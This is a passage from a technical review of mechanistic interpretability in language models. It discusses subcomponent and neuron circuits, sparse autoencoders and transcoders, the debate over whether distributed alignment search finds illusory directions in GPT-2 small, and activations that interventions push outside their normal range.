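The method does better on a check for feature splitting, the tendency of transcoders and sparse autoencoders to divide one feature into several narrower ones when they have room for more. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

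Some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are not safe to remove. When the researchers kept only those with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12% of its training. They also ran an adversarial search for the most damaging removals. The removals found in 20 steps changed the output moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.83. Those found in 320 steps produced a divergence of 40.2.

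Small circuits can conceal this problem. Braun and colleagues also describe a model that gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". With only six subcomponents, the probability rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search could restore any mixture of the others. A circuit chosen to withstand such a search needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. The six-subcomponent circuit is easy to explain, but it leaves out most of what the model needs to predict "her".

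### Behaviours that sit largely in one head

The head remains a good unit for some behaviours. The clearest example is induction, in which a model predicts "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. He et al. measured how much each head of Pythia-160M contributes to induction. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, and the next highest, head 4.6, scored 0.89. They consider it an open question why training gives induction its own head but spreads other functions over several.

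Heads that appear to share a behaviour may also divide it by case, and treating them as one distributed unit can hide this. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that they respond to different amounts of repeated text. Head 5.5 works when a single token recurs, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two, so it predicts C after "A B" if "A B C" came earlier. In real examples of longer repetition, the researchers replaced the first of the repeated tokens so that only one still matched. Average attention from head 5.1 to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that from head 5.5 was still 0.43.

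Even induction is sometimes split between heads. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found a Lorsa unit that performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Head 5.7's average induction score was only 0.62, so an analysis based on that score would attribute the prediction of "you" mainly to head 5.0 and miss about half of the unit.

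## Subject-verb agreement and state capitals traced through single neurons

MLP neurons have a privileged basis and are already part of the model, so they don't need the extra training that produces Lorsa units and parameter subcomponents. They would be the obvious small units to study, but many are polysemantic, so researchers turned to directions learned by sparse autoencoders. For several years, most researchers treated neurons as a weak baseline. Work from 2026 has reopened the question of whether to use neurons by showing that, for some behaviours, circuits of a few hundred neurons are as good as those built from learned features.

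### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first calculates how active each feature i is, then adds up the directions of the active features:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The direction e_i and the number c_i determine when the feature is active, and d_i is what it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

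‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Including the length of d_i prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions. Neither term involves the model's predictions, so training doesn't test whether the model uses these directions.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers set it to ten times its maximum value, the model described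 itself as the bridge.

The researchers then checked whether neurons would have served as well. For a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, they looked for the neuron in any earlier layer whose activations correlated best with the feature's. For 82% of the features, the correlation was 0.3 or less, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the explanations to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. When the researchers read 50 examples of each, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

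This is good evidence about typical neurons, but a particular behaviour may depend on a few atypical ones. The comparison also gives every feature equal weight, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

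### Scoring a circuit for subject-verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares units on a specific behaviour, using an existing benchmark of subject-verb agreement. Given a prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model, Llama 3.1 8B, should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Each prompt is paired with a version that changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse. The simplest of the four templates has just a subject ("The parents"), while the others add a phrase or clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does". For each template, the researchers selected circuits using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others.

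They measured the logit difference m between the correct verb form and the wrong one. Let m(M) be its average for the full model, m(C) its average when everything outside the circuit C takes its mean activation, m(M∖C) its average when the circuit itself does, and m(∅) its average when every unit does. Then

Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

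A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A low completeness score is good because it means that little outside the circuit can produce the right verb. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5, which falls to 1 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 4.6 and the rest of the model reaches 1.2, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Completeness helps detect circuits that omit the backups involved in self-repair. A circuit that included the three name movers in GPT-2 small but not their backups could have high faithfulness, but its completeness score would be too high.

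Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since it can matter at one word and not at another. In one of their circuits for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 counts as three nodes because it appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". A circuit of 200 nodes may therefore contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons. Even 200 nodes is a tiny fraction of the total, since the model has 458,752 MLP neurons and a five-word prompt therefore has over two million nodes.

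### Neurons and MLP outputs

The candidate units were MLP activations (the neurons themselves), MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, as well as SAE features of the last three. For each kind of unit, the researchers estimated every node's effect on the logit difference and kept the highest-scoring nodes.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though a single matrix turns the neuron activations into the output. Each neuron writes along one direction in the residual stream, and that direction generally has a nonzero component in all 4,096 embedding dimensions. A circuit of output coordinates may therefore need thousands of nodes to preserve one neuron's contribution.

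Earlier studies that compared SAEs with "neurons" used these output coordinates as the neurons. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with units that have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons were nearly as sparse a basis as SAE features, even before they changed how they ranked nodes.

That first method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the altered prompt to its value on the original prompt. It averages the gradient of m over the steps and multiplies this average by the total change in activation. Ten steps require ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

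### Attribution with RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It scores a node v as

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v,

where x is the original prompt and x′ the altered one. It takes the gradient in a modified model whose nonlinear parts behave linearly around the prompt. To build this model, RelP treats three things as constants: the attention weights, the number by which normalisation divides the stream, and part of the MLP's nonlinear function.

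A numerical example illustrates the last of these. Llama's MLPs use the SiLU function, which multiplies its input z by a number σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = 2, σ(z) is about 0.88, so the output is about 1.76. The ordinary gradient is about 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the whole output. Holding σ(z) fixed at 0.88 makes the gradient 0.88, and multiplying that by the input gives 1.76, which matches the output.

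RelP also halves the gradients at each neuron in Llama, because each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. If the readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. Without this step, attribution would double every time a path passed through an MLP.

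The researchers used the modified model only to rank the nodes, then tested the resulting circuits in the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved SAE circuits less than neuron circuits, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features of the MLP outputs. Neurons also did well in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in tests where the researchers selected circuits without the altered prompts.

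These circuits explain only part of how the model makes a verb agree with its subject, because they consist of MLP neurons and leave out the attention heads that carry information about the subject to the end of the prompt. Many of the neurons are also hard to label. Neuron 4140 of layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task well. But neuron 12056 of layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

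### Heads compared with finer units

Attribution errors may matter more when the units are smaller. Seth and colleagues compared two levels of granularity on indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B. At the coarser level, each attention head or MLP was one unit, and at the finer level the units were single channels of heads and single MLP neurons. Each circuit kept 70% of the units. The researchers scored it once with the remaining units set to their values on an altered prompt and once with them set to zero:

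| Attribution method | Units | Score with patching | Score with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | Heads and MLPs | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Single gradient | Channels and neurons | 0.893 | −0.350 |
| Integrated gradients | Heads and MLPs | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Integrated gradients | Channels and neurons | 1.000 | 0.241 |

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the original prompt, and 0 means it matches the full model on the altered one. With a single gradient, the finer circuit did so badly under zero ablation that it ranked the wrong name above the correct one. Integrated gradients mostly avoided this problem and took about as long at either level (147 and 140 seconds).

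The table is weak evidence about MLP neurons, however, because the finer level has 1,179,648 units and this model has only 131,072 MLP neurons. The number of remaining units, 89% of the total, exactly matches the number of output coordinates in the model's 512 heads, which have 2,048 each. Those coordinates are embedding dimensions, so they have the same weakness as MLP outputs. A circuit that keeps 70% of all units also can't show which kind of unit gives the smaller explanation.

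### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found groups of learned features for these steps. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

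They used RelP to attribute the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5% of this total, except for 12 they had excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six clusters: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). The clusters match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had used.

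Language models generated 20 descriptions for each neuron, and an automatic test selected the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Some descriptions fit their cluster only loosely. For example, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

To test the clusters, the researchers steered each one by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six clusters, this changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" cluster left the top answer unchanged. The model may not need those neurons to answer this question, or other neurons may do the same job. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

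They then studied neuron 8079 of layer 23 over 50 such questions. This neuron had the strongest attribution in the "say a capital" cluster, where its activation is negative. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

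Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model internally maps states to their capitals. It does suggest that the model has the state's name available before it answers. However, the neuron might only make capitals more likely than states as a type of answer, while other neurons select the right capital, much like the separate relation and subject heads in Pythia.

Neurons and learned features led to similar accounts in different models, which is encouraging. But the similarity is weaker evidence than it could be, because the researchers knew the six categories in advance and left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably full neuron circuit is still too large for a person to read easily. In the subject-verb agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They have since developed a system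 that groups and describes neurons automatically.

### Missing and combined features

A different weakness of learned features is that they only approximate the activations. In the agreement experiments, a circuit of SAE features could include the reconstruction error as a node, but nobody knows what this error represents. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the original computation.

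A larger dictionary reduces the error, and researchers had hoped that a large enough one would contain the model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. It defines a set of units as canonical if the set is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, a technique they call stitching. They added features one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. If a feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, because the smaller SAE had missed that information. Features with higher similarity usually made the reconstruction worse, because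 the combined SAE then represented the same thing twice. They repeated the comparison with successively larger SAEs, up to 12,288 features, and each one contained features that the previous one lacked.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can give each colour and each shape its own feature, so a blue square activates two features. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature, and a blue square then activates only one. Because training penalises activity, it favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features describe the same objects.

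Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions d_i of the first. The meta-SAE expresses each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Features from large SAEs often resembled combinations of features from smaller ones.

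Stitching gives fairly direct evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The evidence about atomic features is harder to interpret because a meta-SAE is biased towards sparse descriptions, like the SAE it analyses, and it examines only directions. A model might still process "Einstein" as one unit in its later layers. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

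### Learned features that copy neurons

Neurons and learned features also overlap more than the results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggested. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 publicly available single-layer transcoders. They looked for features whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of one neuron. These were a minority of each transcoder's features, but in the late layers of Gemma 3 models they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

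The features that copied neurons were also the most reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were copies. Most of the additional features therefore depended on the seed.

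This is consistent with the low correlations Templeton and colleagues found. Their SAE reconstructed the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas a transcoder approximates one MLP and can copy its neurons. The two studies also covered different activation strengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across the full range of activations.

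Transcoders kept some advantages over neurons. In a search for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. In another example, the model translated the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour.

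Keeping only the most active neurons also reproduced the model's predictions badly. Adding a trained linear correction to the output made these neurons better than transcoders at reproducing the predictions, though still worse at reconstructing the MLP's output. Although neurons can be used as units of analysis without training, a small set of them may need some training to stand in for a whole MLP.

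### How much behaviour small groups of neurons explain

Subject-verb agreement may be unusually well suited to analysis at the level of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran ten million prompts, recorded the neurons with the largest estimated effect on each prediction, and grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance.

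They then tested each group on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and the prediction had to stay the same when they kept the group but removed nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers. One group of nine neurons controls whether "is" or "are" follows "there". The model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "are" almost every time, but after the nine neurons were removed, it gave "is" a probability of 0.65.

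Groups of at most 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single group passed in 12 or more layers at once on only 3.3% of prompts. The true share could be higher, since the search examined only the last token of each prompt and could miss groups that work across several positions. Still, these results give little reason to expect 200 neurons to suffice for an arbitrary behaviour.

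Even in a small group, each neuron's contribution can be hard to determine. One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers involved and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none. With only the strongest neuron it was 0.68, yet removing any one of the six, including the strongest, left it between 0.06 and 0.07. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, ablating the neurons one at a time would hide their importance. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

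## A direction that has an effect when its whole layer does not

Researchers who look for small groups of neurons choose among units that the model already has. A direction can combine all the neurons of an MLP in any proportions, so a search over directions has far more freedom. That freedom is a problem because the search can find a direction that changes the model's behaviour when patched, even though patching all the neurons in the MLP leaves the behaviour almost unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such a direction in GPT-2 small. Their finding led to a dispute about what it means for a model to use a direction.

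### How to patch and learn a direction

Let h be the activation vector of some component on one prompt, and h′ its activation vector on another. To patch along a direction u of length 1, a researcher replaces h with

h + (u · h′ − u · h) u.

The result has the same dot product with u as h′ does and matches h in every direction perpendicular to u. To patch a larger subspace, the researcher adds one such term for each of several mutually perpendicular directions.

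*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds u by training. A researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables. DAS then rotates the activation vector, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates the vector back. If those coordinates hold a variable, the network should now give the output that the algorithm gives when only that variable changes. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make this happen as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of replacements that produce the predicted output.

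Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Changing p from 0 to 1 should change the output for (0, 1) to "true". But if we copy only the first neuron's value from the second input, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays "false", because p is spread across both neurons. If we undo the rotation first, we get p and q as separate coordinates, each corresponding to a direction in the hidden layer. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes "true".

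DAS also worked well on a network trained to judge whether two pairs both contained matching objects or neither did. The best learned subspaces reached 100% accuracy, whereas none of the tested groups of whole neurons exceeded 73%.

Even a perfect score can be misleading. In a BERT model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word, so the subspace contained the information needed to work out the relation rather than the relation itself.

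### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues explain their counterexample with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden neurons, with input weights (1, 1, 0) and output weights (1, 0, 2). The hidden activations are therefore (x, x, 0), and the output is 1·x + 0·x + 2·0 = x.

Neuron 1 carries the number x from input to output. Neuron 2 also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. Neuron 3 is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input, but setting it to any other value would change the output.

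Now take the direction e₂ + e₃, which combines neurons 2 and 3 equally. Scaled to length 1, it is u = (0, 1, 1)/√2. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value along u from x′ = −1. The dot product with u changes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, a difference of −√2. Multiplying this by u gives (0, −1, −1), so the activations change from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The output is then 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, exactly as if we had patched neuron 1. The table compares this with the other possible patches:

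| What we patch | Activations before | Activations after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons 2 and 3 separately | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Direction e₂ + e₃ | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

If we treat neurons 2 and 3 as a small MLP, patching the whole MLP doesn't change the output, but patching along the sum of the two neurons reverses it. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of neuron 2, which is disconnected from the output. The direction affects the output only because of neuron 3, which is normally dormant. Patching along it turns the difference in neuron 2 into activity in neuron 3, while neuron 1, which normally carries the number, keeps its original value.

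The same thing can happen in a real MLP whose output matrix is W. Suppose d and s are perpendicular directions of length 1, where d is disconnected, so Wd = 0, and s is dormant. Patching along (d + s)/√2 changes the MLP's output by ½(d · h′ − d · h)Ws. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal proportions of d and s give the largest change.

### The eighth MLP of GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the indirect object identification task. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about the order of the names to the main name movers in layers 9 and 10. The MLP of layer 8 (MLP 8) lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant role for it.

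The researchers patched activations at the last token between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. For example, one prompt was "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the other was the same text with "John and Mary". If a patch transfers the order information, the model's prediction should shift from "Mary" towards "John". They used DAS to learn one direction in the activation space of MLP 8's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

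| What the researchers patched | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Its remaining part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% would bring the average logit difference between the two names to zero. The −8% for the full MLP means that the logit difference rose, so the patch made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In an earlier run, patching the learned direction lowered the logit difference by about 1.3, while patching the full MLP raised it by about 0.4.

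The disconnected part of the direction lies in the null space of the MLP's output matrix, where changes in neuron activations have no effect on the MLP's output. The matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. The learned direction had a component of length 0.65 in the null space and a remainder of length 0.75, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. Activation along the null-space part differed much more between the two name orders than activation along the remainder did. The remainder could affect the output but was nearly dormant on these prompts, so patching it alone had little effect.

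Patching both parts as separate directions also removed the effect, as it did for neurons 2 and 3 in the small network. Each part then takes its own value from the other prompt, so the large difference in the null space can't change the remaining part. Makelov and colleagues repeated this test with 100-dimensional subspaces. In MLP 8, patching the null-space and remaining parts separately reduced the logit difference by 17% instead of 62%. In the residual stream, the corresponding split left the effect about the same, at 200% instead of 190%.

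The researchers also repeated the search with an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as MLP 8's. They left the real MLP in place, patched a learned direction in the random one, and added the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. This direction lowered the logit difference even more than the one from MLP 8. The model had never used the random MLP, so finding such a direction in MLP 8 is not evidence that MLP 8 carries information about name order.

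The direction in the residual stream was much more robust. It kept most of its effect (127.5%) after the researchers removed the part that the name movers can't read. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote values along it that depended on the order of the names. DAS can therefore find both faithful and spurious directions, and researchers need further experiments to tell them apart.

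### Why such directions should be common

Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream along some direction and a later component reads it from that direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP between the two is likely to contain a direction that seems to carry the feature, even if the model doesn't use that MLP for the task.

Such a direction needs a dormant part that could write along v. The output matrix has more columns than rows, and in GPT-2 small nearly all its singular values are well above zero, so some combination of neurons can write along any direction in the residual stream, including v.

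The direction also needs a disconnected part that varies with the feature. The MLP's first matrix multiplies the whole stream, so it passes v on to the neurons along with everything else. The researchers found that much of this information survives the nonlinearity. They could use the neuron activations to predict how far the stream pointed along a random direction, explaining 71% of the variance on average. When they added or subtracted a random direction at 1% of the stream's length, a simple classifier could identify which they had done from the neuron activations 87% of the time. The information also largely survives in the null space, which makes up most of the neuron space.

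These conditions depend on the MLP's position and general shape, not on what it has learned. They should often hold, because many known circuits connect components several layers apart without using most of the MLPs in between.

The argument also applies to fact editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed the model's answer for one landmark to its answer for another, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching the full MLP had a negligible effect, and the directions lost their effect when the researchers removed the null-space part. They also proved that, for any such patch, some ROME-type edit to the MLP's output matrix changes the MLP's output at the patched token in the same way.

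For layers 20 to 35, interventions along one direction could closely approximate actual ROME edits, and these interventions also relied on the null space. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing hadn't located them, since an edit can create a new pathway through an MLP that never stored the fact.

### Whether the direction is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information.

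Wu and colleagues' main objection is that a faithful direction can also rely on the null space. They apply the null-space test to the small network's neuron 1, which carries the number. Its direction (1, 0, 0) is the sum of (0.8, 0, −0.4), which the output weights (1, 0, 2) cancel, and (0.2, 0, 0.4). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along neuron 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. They calculate that patching along the second part alone raises it only to 1.8, 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore classify the faithful direction as an illusion.

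That 20% depends on leaving the second part at its original length. Subspace patching uses directions of length 1, and rescaling the second part to that length raises the output all the way to 5. But the corrected test doesn't show that e₂ + e₃ is spurious either. The parts of both directions outside the null space are multiples of (1, 0, 2), so both pass. The test can't distinguish the faithful direction from the spurious one in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion but not its arithmetic.

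The objection also applies to larger networks. The inputs to a network produce only some of the possible activations, and these activations can vary within the null space of the next matrix as well as outside it. A direction that follows this variation will often have a component in that null space. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that directions like the one in MLP 8 will be common, but see nothing deceptive in that.

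Makelov and colleagues concede that their example depends on the choice of coordinates. We can rotate the three hidden coordinates so that the one along e₂ + e₃ carries the number, another is disconnected and the third is dormant. In this description, neuron 1 is the odd mixture of the disconnected and dormant coordinates. The arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

They also admit that there is no accepted definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and that explanations based on whole components don't automatically take precedence over those based on subspaces. MLP 8 might contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out. Patching the whole MLP would then miss them, much as measuring layer 10 as a whole misses the opposing effects of its heads.

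They still consider this unlikely. If the direction in MLP 8 counted as part of the mechanism, so would a similar direction in every other MLP between the communicating heads, but circuits seem to use few components. The random MLP strengthens their case because the same search succeeds there, even though no mechanism exists. This removes the main evidence for a cancelling mechanism in MLP 8, though it doesn't rule one out. Their argument assumes that heads and MLPs are natural boundaries. If a researcher could freely combine the neurons of MLP 8 with the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, it would be much harder to call the direction spurious.

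Wu and colleagues also question whether the effect in MLP 8 is large enough to need explaining. The patch changed only 4.2% of the predictions, whereas DAS reached about 85% on a reasoning task in their own work. They add that the logit difference can halve without a meaningful change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small starts with a much stronger preference. Its average logit difference of about 3.3 makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would make it only about 6 times as likely.

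Interchange accuracy is also a harsh standard for one component among several. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored about 0%. By that standard, they would have to dismiss even the two S-inhibition heads, which belong to the known circuit. Their results for larger units agree with the original study. Accuracy was about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the neurons of MLP 8.

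Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. It is unsurprising that a direction trained on so little data makes the model return the other prompt's answer, and that direction might not work for any other fact. The criticism doesn't apply to the MLP 8 experiment, which tested its direction on new prompts.

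More measurements may not resolve the disagreement over the word "illusion". Patching the whole state shows how much of an effect the network itself produces. But Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this doesn't settle whether the rest of the effect is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues argue, "evidence of latent causal structure".

### States the model never reaches by itself

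The patch along e₂ + e₃ produces the activations (1, 0, −1), which no input to the small network can produce. This alone doesn't make the patch misleading. Patching neuron 1 produces (−1, 1, 0), which no input can produce either, and that is harmless because the output doesn't depend on neuron 2.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions commonly create activations that the network does not normally produce. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes, combining coordinates from some pair of activations gives a point outside the shape. In language models,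 they measured departures from the usual distribution of activations after DAS, after patching with the difference between two averages, and after replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions.

They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the researcher is making a claim about. The simplest case is a change in the null space of the next matrix. Another is a patch that gives a variable an unusual size when the network uses only its sign.

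A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Normal A inputs activate the first or second unit, and normal B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to either of the two kinds of B input makes the network classify it as A. One kind then activates the first unit, as a normal A input might, but the other activates only the third unit, which no normal input activates. The patch would seem to have worked the same way both times if we looked only at the output.

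A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of the network, the network still classifies the second patched input as A in some contexts, but as a third class, C, in others. The context signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce C, but with the patch it only has to exceed 0.75. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would not see this change.

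The direction in MLP 8 fits this account because a dormant direction, by definition, hardly varies on normal inputs. The patch uses variation in the null space, which would have no effect on its own, to push the dormant part to unusual values.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS training objective. For each patch, they average the normal activations from inputs that already have the intended values of the variables. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, grows as the patched vector moves away from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to normal ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version that replaced the usual objective reduced the measured departure from normal states from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The directions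 it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues caution that even a small departure may activate a hidden pathway. They also think no general list of harmless departures is possible, because whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. They recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

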